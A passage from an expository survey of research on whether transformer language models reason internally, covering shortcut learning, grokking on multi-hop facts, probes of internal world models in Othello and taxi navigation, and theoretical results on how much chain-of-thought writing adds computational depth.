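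Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which may be too strong for the network trained on the "rules first" sample. That network scored above 99% on unfamiliar problems of up to two rounds, so it may have learned a sound procedure for short derivations and used statistics for longer ones. This explanation doesn't fit the other network, which failed even on problems that needed a single round.

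Better training data may prevent much of this failure. Vompa and Tammet's deeper networks did well when answering similar puzzles directly, perhaps partly because the paired puzzles in their training data made counting less useful. But their networks and the rest of their data differed from those used in 2022.

### Shortcuts that are correct algorithms

A network can also skip steps and still reach the right answer by a valid method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies this with finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a sequence of symbols, and a table gives its next state for each current state and symbol. Following 100 symbols one at a time takes 100 lookups, or 100 layers if each layer does one. The paper calls a method a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of symbols.

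They prove that a transformer can always use such a shortcut. It can combine neighbouring changes of state in pairs, as with the shuffled cups, so its depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. This works even if the changes are irreversible, but the network's width has to be about equal to the number of states.

A network can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break these automata down into counters that restart after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that some input symbols overwrite. The proof doesn't cover automata that include something as complex as shuffling five objects, and a fixed number of layers is probably not enough for those.

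For example, a robot in a corridor moves one cell left or right at each command, and stays put if a wall is in the way. Replaying the commands one by one would give its position, but a two-layer network can compute it for a corridor of any length. The network finds the last moment when the robot was at either end and counts the moves since then. The result is exact because no wall can have blocked the robot since that moment. If it was last at the left end and has since moved right three times and left once, it is now two cells from that end.

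Training does find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. On every automaton, including shuffles of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. The networks had seen far too few of the possible sequences to memorise them. In a network trained on the corridor task, some attention heads located the robot's last contact with a wall, as in the theoretical method. Training was unstable, though, and more complex automata needed more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal later found shortcuts of this kind in their own experiments on shuffles of five objects.

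These networks did much worse on unfamiliar inputs. If each symbol either flips a switch or does nothing, a transformer can find the final position by counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd. With 100 symbols and flips occurring half the time, the count is between 35 and 65 in about 99.8% of sequences, so training rarely includes other counts. When Liu and colleagues changed the frequency of flips, accuracy fell, and the network did badly on counts that were rare or absent in training. It also failed on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, made no errors in these tests. Neither did a transformer trained to output each state and attend mainly to recent ones.

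Counting flips is a correct algorithm as long as the network can classify every count as odd or even. The trained network seems to have learned to do this only for counts that appeared in training. This failure differs from relying on the number of rules in SimpleLogic, which is only correlated with the answer. It also shows a drawback of parallel methods. A step-by-step solution needs to represent only the two positions of the switch, which both occur constantly in training, while the parallel solution needs to represent a count with 101 possible values, many of which rarely occur.

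### Partial solutions from the training data

A network could also piece an answer together from parts of calculations it has seen before. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented the calculation for each problem as a graph that links every intermediate result to those it depends on. They then counted how often the whole calculation behind each intermediate result had appeared in the training data. These partial calculations had appeared more often for problems the models got right than for those they got wrong. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models may succeed by matching patterns rather than by general reasoning.

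A network that was gradually learning a general rule might also master the most frequent cases first, so the correlation does not rule out that explanation. Telling the two explanations apart requires examining a network's internals and following it through training.

### What long training produces

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer to answer two-hop questions about an invented world. The world has 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each, similar to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data contained all 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop combinations, such as the year in which Barack's wife was born. The researchers isolated a random 5% of the facts, so the network saw them on their own but never in a combination.

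Wang and colleagues trained a network that, after about 14,000 steps, got more than 99% of its training examples right but at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts it had already seen combined with others. It seemed to have memorised its examples. When they trained it for about 50 times as long, it became almost perfect on these new combinations, a late improvement known as grokking. It never learned to combine facts it had seen only in isolation with each other, even after two million steps.

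The network had formed a two-stage circuit in which the first five layers looked up the bridge, here Michelle, and the last three used it to look up the year. Replacing the hidden state that held the bridge had little effect on the answer before the late improvement and a much larger effect afterwards. The network apparently memorised each combination as a unit at first and later switched to making two hops.

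Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each method has to store. Memorisation requires storing the 40,000 facts and the 274,000 combinations, or about 314,000 items. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller and so favours the method that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the improvement came earlier with stronger weight decay and with more combinations per fact. With 18 combinations per fact instead of about seven, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training examples. Adding data while keeping the number of combinations per fact the same did not make the improvement come earlier in this way.

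The need for two copies also explains the failure on isolated facts. A transformer's layers have separate weights, so a fact stored in the lower layers isn't available to the upper ones. The network stores each isolated fact in its lower layers, and nothing in training rewards storing another copy in the upper layers, where the second hop takes place.

Comparisons also use two facts, but they don't have this problem because neither lookup depends on the other. To decide which of two people is older, the network looks up both ages at the same time, in the same lower layers but at different positions, and the upper layers compare them. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it could compare entities even when it had seen the relevant facts only in isolation.

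In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out the ages of some entities and gave only comparisons between them and others. The trained network compared two such entities correctly in 99.3% of cases, where guessing would give about 33%. It had worked out most of the missing ages from the comparisons during training, so much of the inference behind its immediate answers happened before the question was asked. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from that time, received the facts in the prompt and scored no more than 37.3%, with or without written reasoning. The small network had the advantage of long training on exactly these facts.

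### Facts that appear in only one role

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) confirms this account and makes it more precise. It tests the two hops separately and finds that networks can learn to use an isolated fact for the first hop but not for the second. To see why, it takes the hidden state for a bridge entity from one fact and inserts it into a question that reaches the same entity through another fact. As training goes on, the swap leaves the answer unchanged more often, and accuracy on new questions rises too. First hops therefore seem to generalise once the network represents an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

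The second hop fails because of what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. After layer 5, a linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplied as hidden states. This substantially improved performance on the second hop, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions. Running the same layers twice also helped.

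Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved the problem by changing only the training data. They showed the network each fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as a second hop. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the network eventually combined isolated facts perfectly. This worked only if the other facts also appeared in the new format and the network still trained on their two-hop combinations. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network learned to combine only some of them.

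In the original world of 2,000 entities, performance on isolated facts began to improve much later and was still incomplete when training ended. Venuto and Venuto think longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to check. Their result revises Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a transformer needs some way to share knowledge between layers. An ordinary transformer can do without one, at least on a small scale, if it is trained on each fact in both roles. A model that needs such training still falls short of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, and this need may help explain why Balesni and colleagues' large models could not combine the invented facts they were taught.

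Correct answers about unseen combinations can still come from a shortcut. Venuto and Venuto discuss an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2026), who taught a network to map each bridge entity to itself. The network then answered two-hop questions without having seen any in training. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a direct association between the start of the question and the answer. When Venuto and Venuto adapted the method to their more varied questions, accuracy was zero.

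### The cost of each further hop

Longer chains require much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The model also saw questions of the type "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with two, three or four hops, and had to answer immediately. The table shows how many training questions were enough for at least 80% accuracy on new ones:

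| Hops | Possible questions | Enough for training | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The amounts are rough because Yao and colleagues tried only a few dataset sizes, and for two hops they didn't test whether a smaller set would be enough. Still, each extra hop took about ten times as much data. The share of possible questions the model needed went down, so it wasn't simply memorising. Most of the increase in data comes from the number of ways to combine relations. When every four-hop question used the same relations for its first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough again.

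The order of training also matters. Models that trained on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, learned to answer four-hop questions from 100,000 examples of them instead of two million. Mixing the same questions from the start helped much less. With the gradual schedule, the model first forms a circuit for the early hops, then builds on it for the later hops.

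Yao and colleagues studied the four-hop model by replacing hidden states at the last position before the answer. Changing the first person in the chain mattered most in the first layer, the second person mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in later layers. The model therefore seemed to look up one person after another, so longer chains would take proportionally more layers.

They also prove that some sets of relations require at least

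*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

layers for *k* hops, where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the width of the hidden states and *H* the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. It works by showing that a network with fewer layers couldn't carry enough information about the combined relations to the final positions.

This bound is very weak for realistic networks. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (768 numbers per hidden state and 12 heads), it doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than about a million hops. It also doesn't rule out a wide network that joins relations before identifying the person, as in the shortcuts of Liu and colleagues. The claim that the number of layers must grow in step with the number of hops therefore rests mainly on observations of trained models,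 and another way of training might produce a shallower method.

Large models learn from natural text, which Abramov and colleagues (2025) found often contains too few combined facts to trigger grokking. They also found that adding artificial ones can help. Pan and colleagues cite this work in their survey, along with evidence that large models grok different subjects at different times. This might be one reason these models combine some kinds of fact much better than others.

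### Procedures inside small networks

A single network can contain both a rule and a shortcut. The tree-climbing transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues has two fallback methods for long paths. In one, it climbs from several nodes in parallel and stores the resulting stretches of path at positions that no longer have another use, such as commas. Replacing the contents of these positions with those from another tree hardly changed the network's predictions for paths of up to five edges but changed them considerably for longer ones.

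The other method is a guess, in which the last two layers favour nodes directly below the current one that branch further, because a node with no branches is usually a dead end. The guess is often right because long paths tend to have few side branches in the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues generated. The network could look as if it relied on crude statistics if it were tested only on long paths, whereas testing it only on short paths would show an exact procedure.

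The task is difficult partly because the network has to write the path from the top down, so it has to identify which branch leads to the goal before it can write the first node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer has enough capacity to write the path from the goal to the root, because each step then only requires finding the node above.

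General graphs are harder than trees because several routes can lead to the same point. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to choose the next step on a path from a start to a goal in graphs of up to 41 points. In ordinary random graphs, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough to find the right direction, and networks trained on them did badly when they had to look further. The researchers then designed graphs in which every search distance was equally common and simple clues didn't help. Networks trained on these were almost perfect, including on the ordinary graphs.

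This partly answers the pessimism of Zhang and colleagues, because finding a path in a graph is equivalent to finding a proof when every rule has one premise. Saparov and colleagues got a similar result when they presented the graphs as sentences of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". These results don't settle the question for rules with several premises, which SimpleLogic includes.

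The networks had learned to merge paths, much as in the doubling method for reachability. The hidden state for each point records which other points are within reach, and each layer can combine two such records. Brinkmann and colleagues had found that merging served as a backup for long paths, but these networks used it as their main method. They didn't always merge the longest stretches available, since they had more layers than their training graphs required. This may be why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also succeeded at 13 and 14 steps but not at longer ones.

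With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, however, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger didn't reliably reduce the number of examples they needed. Three layers were enough when the networks could search one step at a time, but larger graphs were still difficult. The networks in these experiments were all small, and Saparov and colleagues suggest that a gradual training schedule might help. Such a schedule later reduced the data that Yao and colleagues needed for four-hop questions by a factor of 20. But those questions name every relation to follow, whereas a graph search also has to rule out branches that don't reach the goal.

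## Whether models track the state of a situation internally

The graph-searching networks of Saparov and colleagues recorded, for each point, which other points were reachable from it. The explicit-model claim predicts something similar whenever a network draws inferences. Testing the claim requires evidence that a trained network represents the situation and that its answers depend on that representation.

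### Reading the board and changing it

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact about the situation from a network's hidden states. If the probe predicts the fact correctly on new examples, the hidden states contain information about it. However, a powerful probe may compute the fact from cruder information, and the network may not use the information at all. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by altering a hidden state so that it encodes a different situation, then check whether the output changes to match.

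Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another network, trained without the quarter of possible games that open on one particular square, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

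A probe with one hidden layer identified the contents of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the first probe's success came from what the network had learned. Li and colleagues then adjusted the hidden states at the last move, layer by layer, until the probe reported a board with one square changed, and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on that board. The adjustment reduced the average number of mismatches per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have memorised the moves for those boards, so it must have derived them from the squares.

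The error rate of a simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the hidden numbers, never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A weighted-sum probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers described the state in the wrong terms.

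Later work extended the result to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned the board layout. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a weighted-sum probe can recover the board even from a one-layer network. One layer is too few to replay a game move by move, so a network can have a model of the board without updating it in steps.

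The network also doesn't always depend on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right set of legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough once most squares are full. Changing the encoded board still changed the moves in these positions, so the network seems to use more than one method.

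### Combining changes instead of updating a state

Tracking shuffled objects, such as cups, is a harder test because each shuffle can move all of them. Li, Guo and Andreas (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025) trained small language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The model had to output the current arrangement after each shuffle. The obvious method is to store the arrangement and update it with every shuffle, which would take one layer per shuffle. If the model did this, a probe would find the correct arrangement at one more position with each layer.

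Instead, the number of positions roughly doubled with each layer, as expected if the model combines shuffles in pairs. At the eighth position, the first layer combines shuffles 7 and 8, the second combines 5 to 8, and the third combines all eight. As a further check, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states from the start up to a chosen position. In deeper layers, they had to restore a longer stretch to recover the original answer, because the information had already moved towards the end.

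Other models used a second method, which relies on the fact that any shuffle amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps. These models first counted the odd shuffles, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then apparently combined shuffles in pairs to find the right one among the rest. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes just on the order of the training data. Models that used only pairing generalised better, but with both methods accuracy fell steeply beyond a certain sequence length, usually close to the length used in training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) concludes from similar experiments that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length.

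The vectors inside these models mostly represent changes in the situation. For example, the combination of shuffles 5 to 8 describes how the cups move between two moments, not where they are at either. The models represent a full arrangement only after combining every shuffle since the start. This satisfies the explicit-model claim if any structured representation counts, but it isn't the kind of model Johnson-Laird had in mind, which depicts a situation.

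### Architectures that carry a running state

A recurrent network does update a stored state with every token, but this makes it slow to train, since each update has to wait for the last. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a compromise. In each layer, the state *h* after token *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) *h*(*t* − 1) + *B*(*t*) *x*(*t*),

where *x*(*t*) is the current input and *A*(*t*) and *B*(*t*) are matrices, tables of numbers that determine how much of each entry goes into each new one. The update contains only multiplication and addition, so a computer can combine many updates in parallel.

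*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that this convenience limits what the models can track. After three tokens, the first state has been multiplied by *A*(3)*A*(2)*A*(1), so the model's ability to track changes depends on which matrices the design allows. In some designs, *A* is the same for every token. In Mamba-style models it is diagonal, as *PICASO* (2025) notes, so each entry of the state is multiplied only by its own number. Circuits of fixed depth can compute long products of either kind. These models therefore stay within TC0, as transformers do, and if TC0 is smaller than NC1, they cannot track five shuffled cups through sequences of arbitrary length.

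Suppose (1, 0) means a ball is under the left cup and (0, 1) means it is under the right. A swap must exchange the two entries, which a diagonal matrix cannot do because multiplying 0 by any number gives 0. The term *B*(*t*)*x*(*t*) doesn't help, since it depends on the current input and not on where the ball was. With two cups, a model can get around this by storing a single number and reversing its sign at each swap. With five cups, the proof rules out any such trick that works at every length, again assuming the two classes differ.

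The remedy is to use a matrix that depends on the token and can mix the numbers in the state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* tests a small extension of this kind and finds that it learns to combine permutations with a single layer, as a recurrent network does. The paper leaves open whether the design is practical for large language models. For a state of 1,000 numbers, a general matrix has a million entries, while a diagonal one has only 1,000 to set. But a restricted set of matrices could be enough. Any shuffle of five cups takes at most four swaps, so a layer that could apply four swaps per token could track the cups.

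### Objects in boxes

Stories are easier in one respect, because they name the things that change. A common test describes the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes. For example, a watch goes into Box 1, a jar comes out of Box 2, and an apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains the". *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that when Kim and Schuster introduced the test in 2023, models trained only on text failed it entirely, even with 175 billion parameters. It finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters can now track objects, and that they do better than people on naturalistic stories.

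The best recent evidence on how large models track state comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They trained weighted-sum probes on the hidden state at the last word before the answer. In the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. These figures count only objects that the text mentions. The box's earlier contents did not show up in earlier layers either. The model seems to collect the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than updating the contents of every box as it reads.

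Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal by tagging the object as removed, without tying the tag to a box. The standard test can't reveal this, because each object appears in only one box. They therefore wrote new cases in which the tag should cause errors. If there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, for instance, removing the first should make the model leave out the second. The table shows how often the predicted error occurred:

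| Case | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| Text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag from the hidden state brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two cases. This is strong evidence because the researchers predicted the failures from the mechanism before looking for them. The account fits the larger model less well, because that model almost never made the third error. A weighted-sum probe can miss a state written in unexpected terms, as it did in Othello, or one spread over many positions.

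### Good routes and an incoherent map

A network can choose legal moves almost perfectly without representing the state of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

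They therefore propose two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second, distinction, checks whether the model recognises continuations that are possible after one sequence but not the other when the states differ. Both tests assess the model's picture of the world by the consistency of its behaviour, without examining hidden states.

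Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time. Yet the network scored 0.10 out of 1 for compression and 0.20 for distinction. A network trained on random walks scored 0.50 and 1.00. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes, it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much more accurate.

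The incoherence made the shortest-route network fragile when it was forced off its chosen route. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust and still completed half of its routes when they replaced 75% of its turns.

Their seating puzzles are the closest of these experiments to logical inference. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the possibilities. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible, much like the mental models in Johnson-Laird's theory. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements left only one arrangement. But its compression score was 0.21, and the eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53, which means that a model often accepted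 different further statements after two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open. A system that updated an explicit set of possibilities would not do this unless it made mistakes in reading the set or adding to it.

### A faithful map used unreliably

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same random-walk taxi network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the hidden states at least 90% of the time. Using a probe tested on intersections left out of its training, they could also predict which intersection a legal turn leads to in 89% of cases.

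To test whether the network uses the map, the researchers chose two intersections next to the same destination, each requiring a different turn to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they edited the hidden state to encode the second. The network then chose the turn that would be correct from the second intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections and none when they made no edit. A separate representation, which they call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

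Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to interference. The network represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its hidden state, so their patterns overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which training almost never included, the pattern for the true position weakens and a wrong one can take over. Strengthening the correct pattern throughout the ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 94 failed compression tests they inspected, the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection, and the error came later in the ride.

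The network also keeps a running estimate of its location, based on its estimates at several earlier points in the ride. Erasing those earlier estimates made the current location harder to read from the network, while erasing the earlier turns did not. A transformer can therefore learn to update a state, at least in a fixed town. This is not a loop, because each token can only read from lower layers of earlier tokens, so passing an estimate to a later token uses up a layer each time.

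The reply doesn't hold for all the taxi networks. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections. Training on random walks produced a much better map, and changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a map closer to the real one when the network also learns to predict its own next hidden state.

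### Orbits and what counts as a model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a network has a model of the world by examining how it learns new tasks. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and some did not include the distance. For a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law each time.

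Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network initially treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as numbers, added noise to make predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They measured how well a probe could read the force and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, with 1 as a perfect score. When the network saw only the last two positions, the probe scored 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. With 100 positions, it scored about 0.9 for force and 0.998 for the ellipse, and the network's predictions were more accurate.

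A network can thus lack Newton's model but have Kepler's, whose parts also represent real features of the orbit. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up than the original, and because they relied only on probes, they did not show that the network uses either quantity. Still, failing to find one state in a network doesn't rule out that it tracks another.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a general version of their test. They give each state a random label, train the network on a few labelled examples, and check whether it treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. On a corridor with five cells, recurrent and state-space models scored between 0.57 and 0.78 for treating inputs that lead to the same cell alike, while a transformer scored 0.48. Carrying a running state seems to help here, even though the task is not too hard for a network of fixed depth.

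How demanding each standard is can be seen from transformers trained on random Othello games:

| Test | What counts as a model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden states contain the board | 99.6% of squares correct |
| Intervention | Changing the encoded board changes the moves to match | 0.10 mismatches per position, down from 2.72 |
| Coherence | The same board allows the same continuations, and different boards don't | Good scores for compression and distinction |
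| New tasks | The network learns new labels as if they depended on the board | No better than an untrained network |

The last result may reflect what training rewards. When Vafa and colleagues trained a Mamba network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They infer that such networks group boards that allow the same moves. The taxi network similarly groups intersections by their legal turns, but it still distinguishes individual intersections. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still have a complete model.

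### Used, but not shown to be necessary

When researchers change a network's internal representation of an Othello board or a taxi's position, its answers change in the predicted way. This shows that these particular networks use their representations to produce answers, but not that the tasks require them. To show that, researchers would have to show that networks without such representations fail at the tasks.

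The shortest-route taxi network is evidence that a model can perform well without accurately tracking the situation. It found nearly all the shortest routes in ordinary conditions, even though most intersections could not be read reliably from its hidden states. It did have information about the direction of its goal and some about its position, so it succeeded with a poor internal model rather than without one. In the box tasks and seating puzzles, too, language models often gave correct answers without keeping the whole situation up to date or treating equivalent situations alike.

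The taxi networks with better maps handled detours much better, but this doesn't establish even the weaker claim that a network needs a good model to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Those networks had trained on random walks, which wander much as a ride with detours does, so the training data could explain both the better maps and the robustness. Among the networks trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues found that smaller ones handled detours better than the large one, although their maps were about equally good. How reliably a network uses its map can evidently matter as much as the map itself.

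## Written chain of thought as added serial computation

The taxi network of Beckmann and colleagues had to use up a layer each time it passed its estimate of the taxi's position to a later token. A model can avoid this by writing the intermediate result down, because the written word enters the network again at the first layer. In theory, a network with a fixed number of layers can then solve problems of any serial depth if it writes enough. How much trained models gain in practice depends on the task and on what they have learned to write.

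### How a written word adds depth

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 20's output can influence layers 21 and above, at the same position or at later ones, but never layer 1. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the choice of the next token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A network with 26 layers can therefore apply up to 26,000 layers in sequence while it writes 1,000 tokens, though it reaches that maximum only if each token depends on the one before.

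Suppose again that the text gives the rules "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D", followed by "A holds". The model then extends the text as follows:

| Latest addition to the text | State: letters recorded as true | Work that remains for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | Match A with "A implies B" |
| "B holds" | A, B | Match B with "B implies C" |
| "C holds" | A, B, C | Match C with "C implies D" |
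| "D holds" | A, B, C, D | Answer yes |

Each addition takes at least two tokens, but only the one that names the letter requires an inference.

A written token preserves very little of the hidden state that produced it. In the smallest GPT-2, a hidden state has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys fewer than 16 bits. In the pass that writes "B", the model's upper layers may also compute that C follows, but the token doesn't record this. If the model was only 70% sure of B, B still appears in the text as a plain assertion.

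Later positions can also attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, so the model doesn't have to start from the words alone. But each layer can use only what lower layers computed. If layer 20 computed C, only layers 21 and above can use it in the next pass. The network could also recompute the earlier hidden states by reading the text again, so the text determines all the state that carries over from one token to the next.

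### How many steps are enough

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is. The transformer writes the output of one gate per token. The vector for each position in the text specifies the type of the next gate and which values are its inputs. Attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. For example, to compute "*y* and not *x*" with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the model first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate. It then reads that 1 and *y*, and writes 1, the output of the AND gate.

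This construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position vectors, so each input length may need a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use a single network for all lengths. It simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. Their proof assumes slight changes to the usual attention and normalisation. The power of the network depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*:

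| Written steps | What the network can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Multiplying two numbers |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with about log *n* bits of memory | No known problem for which these steps help |
| About *n* | At least every finite automaton | Tracking five shuffled cups |
| About *n*² | At least reachability | Following one-premise rules listed in any order |
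| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P | Drawing conclusions from Horn clauses |

The last row covers the logical problems that even networks whose depth grows polylogarithmically probably can't solve. The row gives little information about cost, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

A logarithmic number of steps helps little because a circuit can check every possible chain of thought in parallel. If a model writes 20 tokens that are each 0 or 1, there are about a million possible chains. The circuit can check whether the model would have written every token in each chain, then take the answer from the chain that passes. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that such short chains add nothing under their assumptions about numerical precision.

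Repeating layers about log *n* times is much more powerful than writing the same number of tokens, because each repetition passes on more information. With enough filler tokens, the repeated layers solve reachability. A repeated layer updates the hidden states at every position, so one round of doubling can update the network's information about every pair of letters. A written token adds only one word, so written steps add depth without much parallel work between them.

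### How many steps are necessary

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that some tasks require long chains. Their proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. They study hard attention, in which each attention head reads from exactly one position. The number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input when these networks decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s (parity), compute the middle digit of a product, or find the median of a list. For reachability, it must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list of arrows.

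The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that the chain is much shorter than the input. One can fix some of the input symbols so that the attention heads focus on them and each hidden state depends on only a few of the other symbols. Fixing those few as well, for every token in the short chain, determines the whole chain and the answer while many input symbols are still free. This contradicts the definition of parity, under which changing any one free symbol must change the answer.

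Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, so the need for steps here comes from hard attention. A head that averages over many positions can count the 1s at once. Amiri and colleagues argue that the bound is still relevant to real transformers, which have trouble learning functions whose output can change when any single input symbol changes. They trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 symbols, with a chain that gave the parity after each symbol. The networks still succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third result, but failed when it was much shorter. Replacing the results with dots helped far less. It is still an open question whether ordinary attention allows much shorter chains that a network can also learn.

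### One long chain or many short ones

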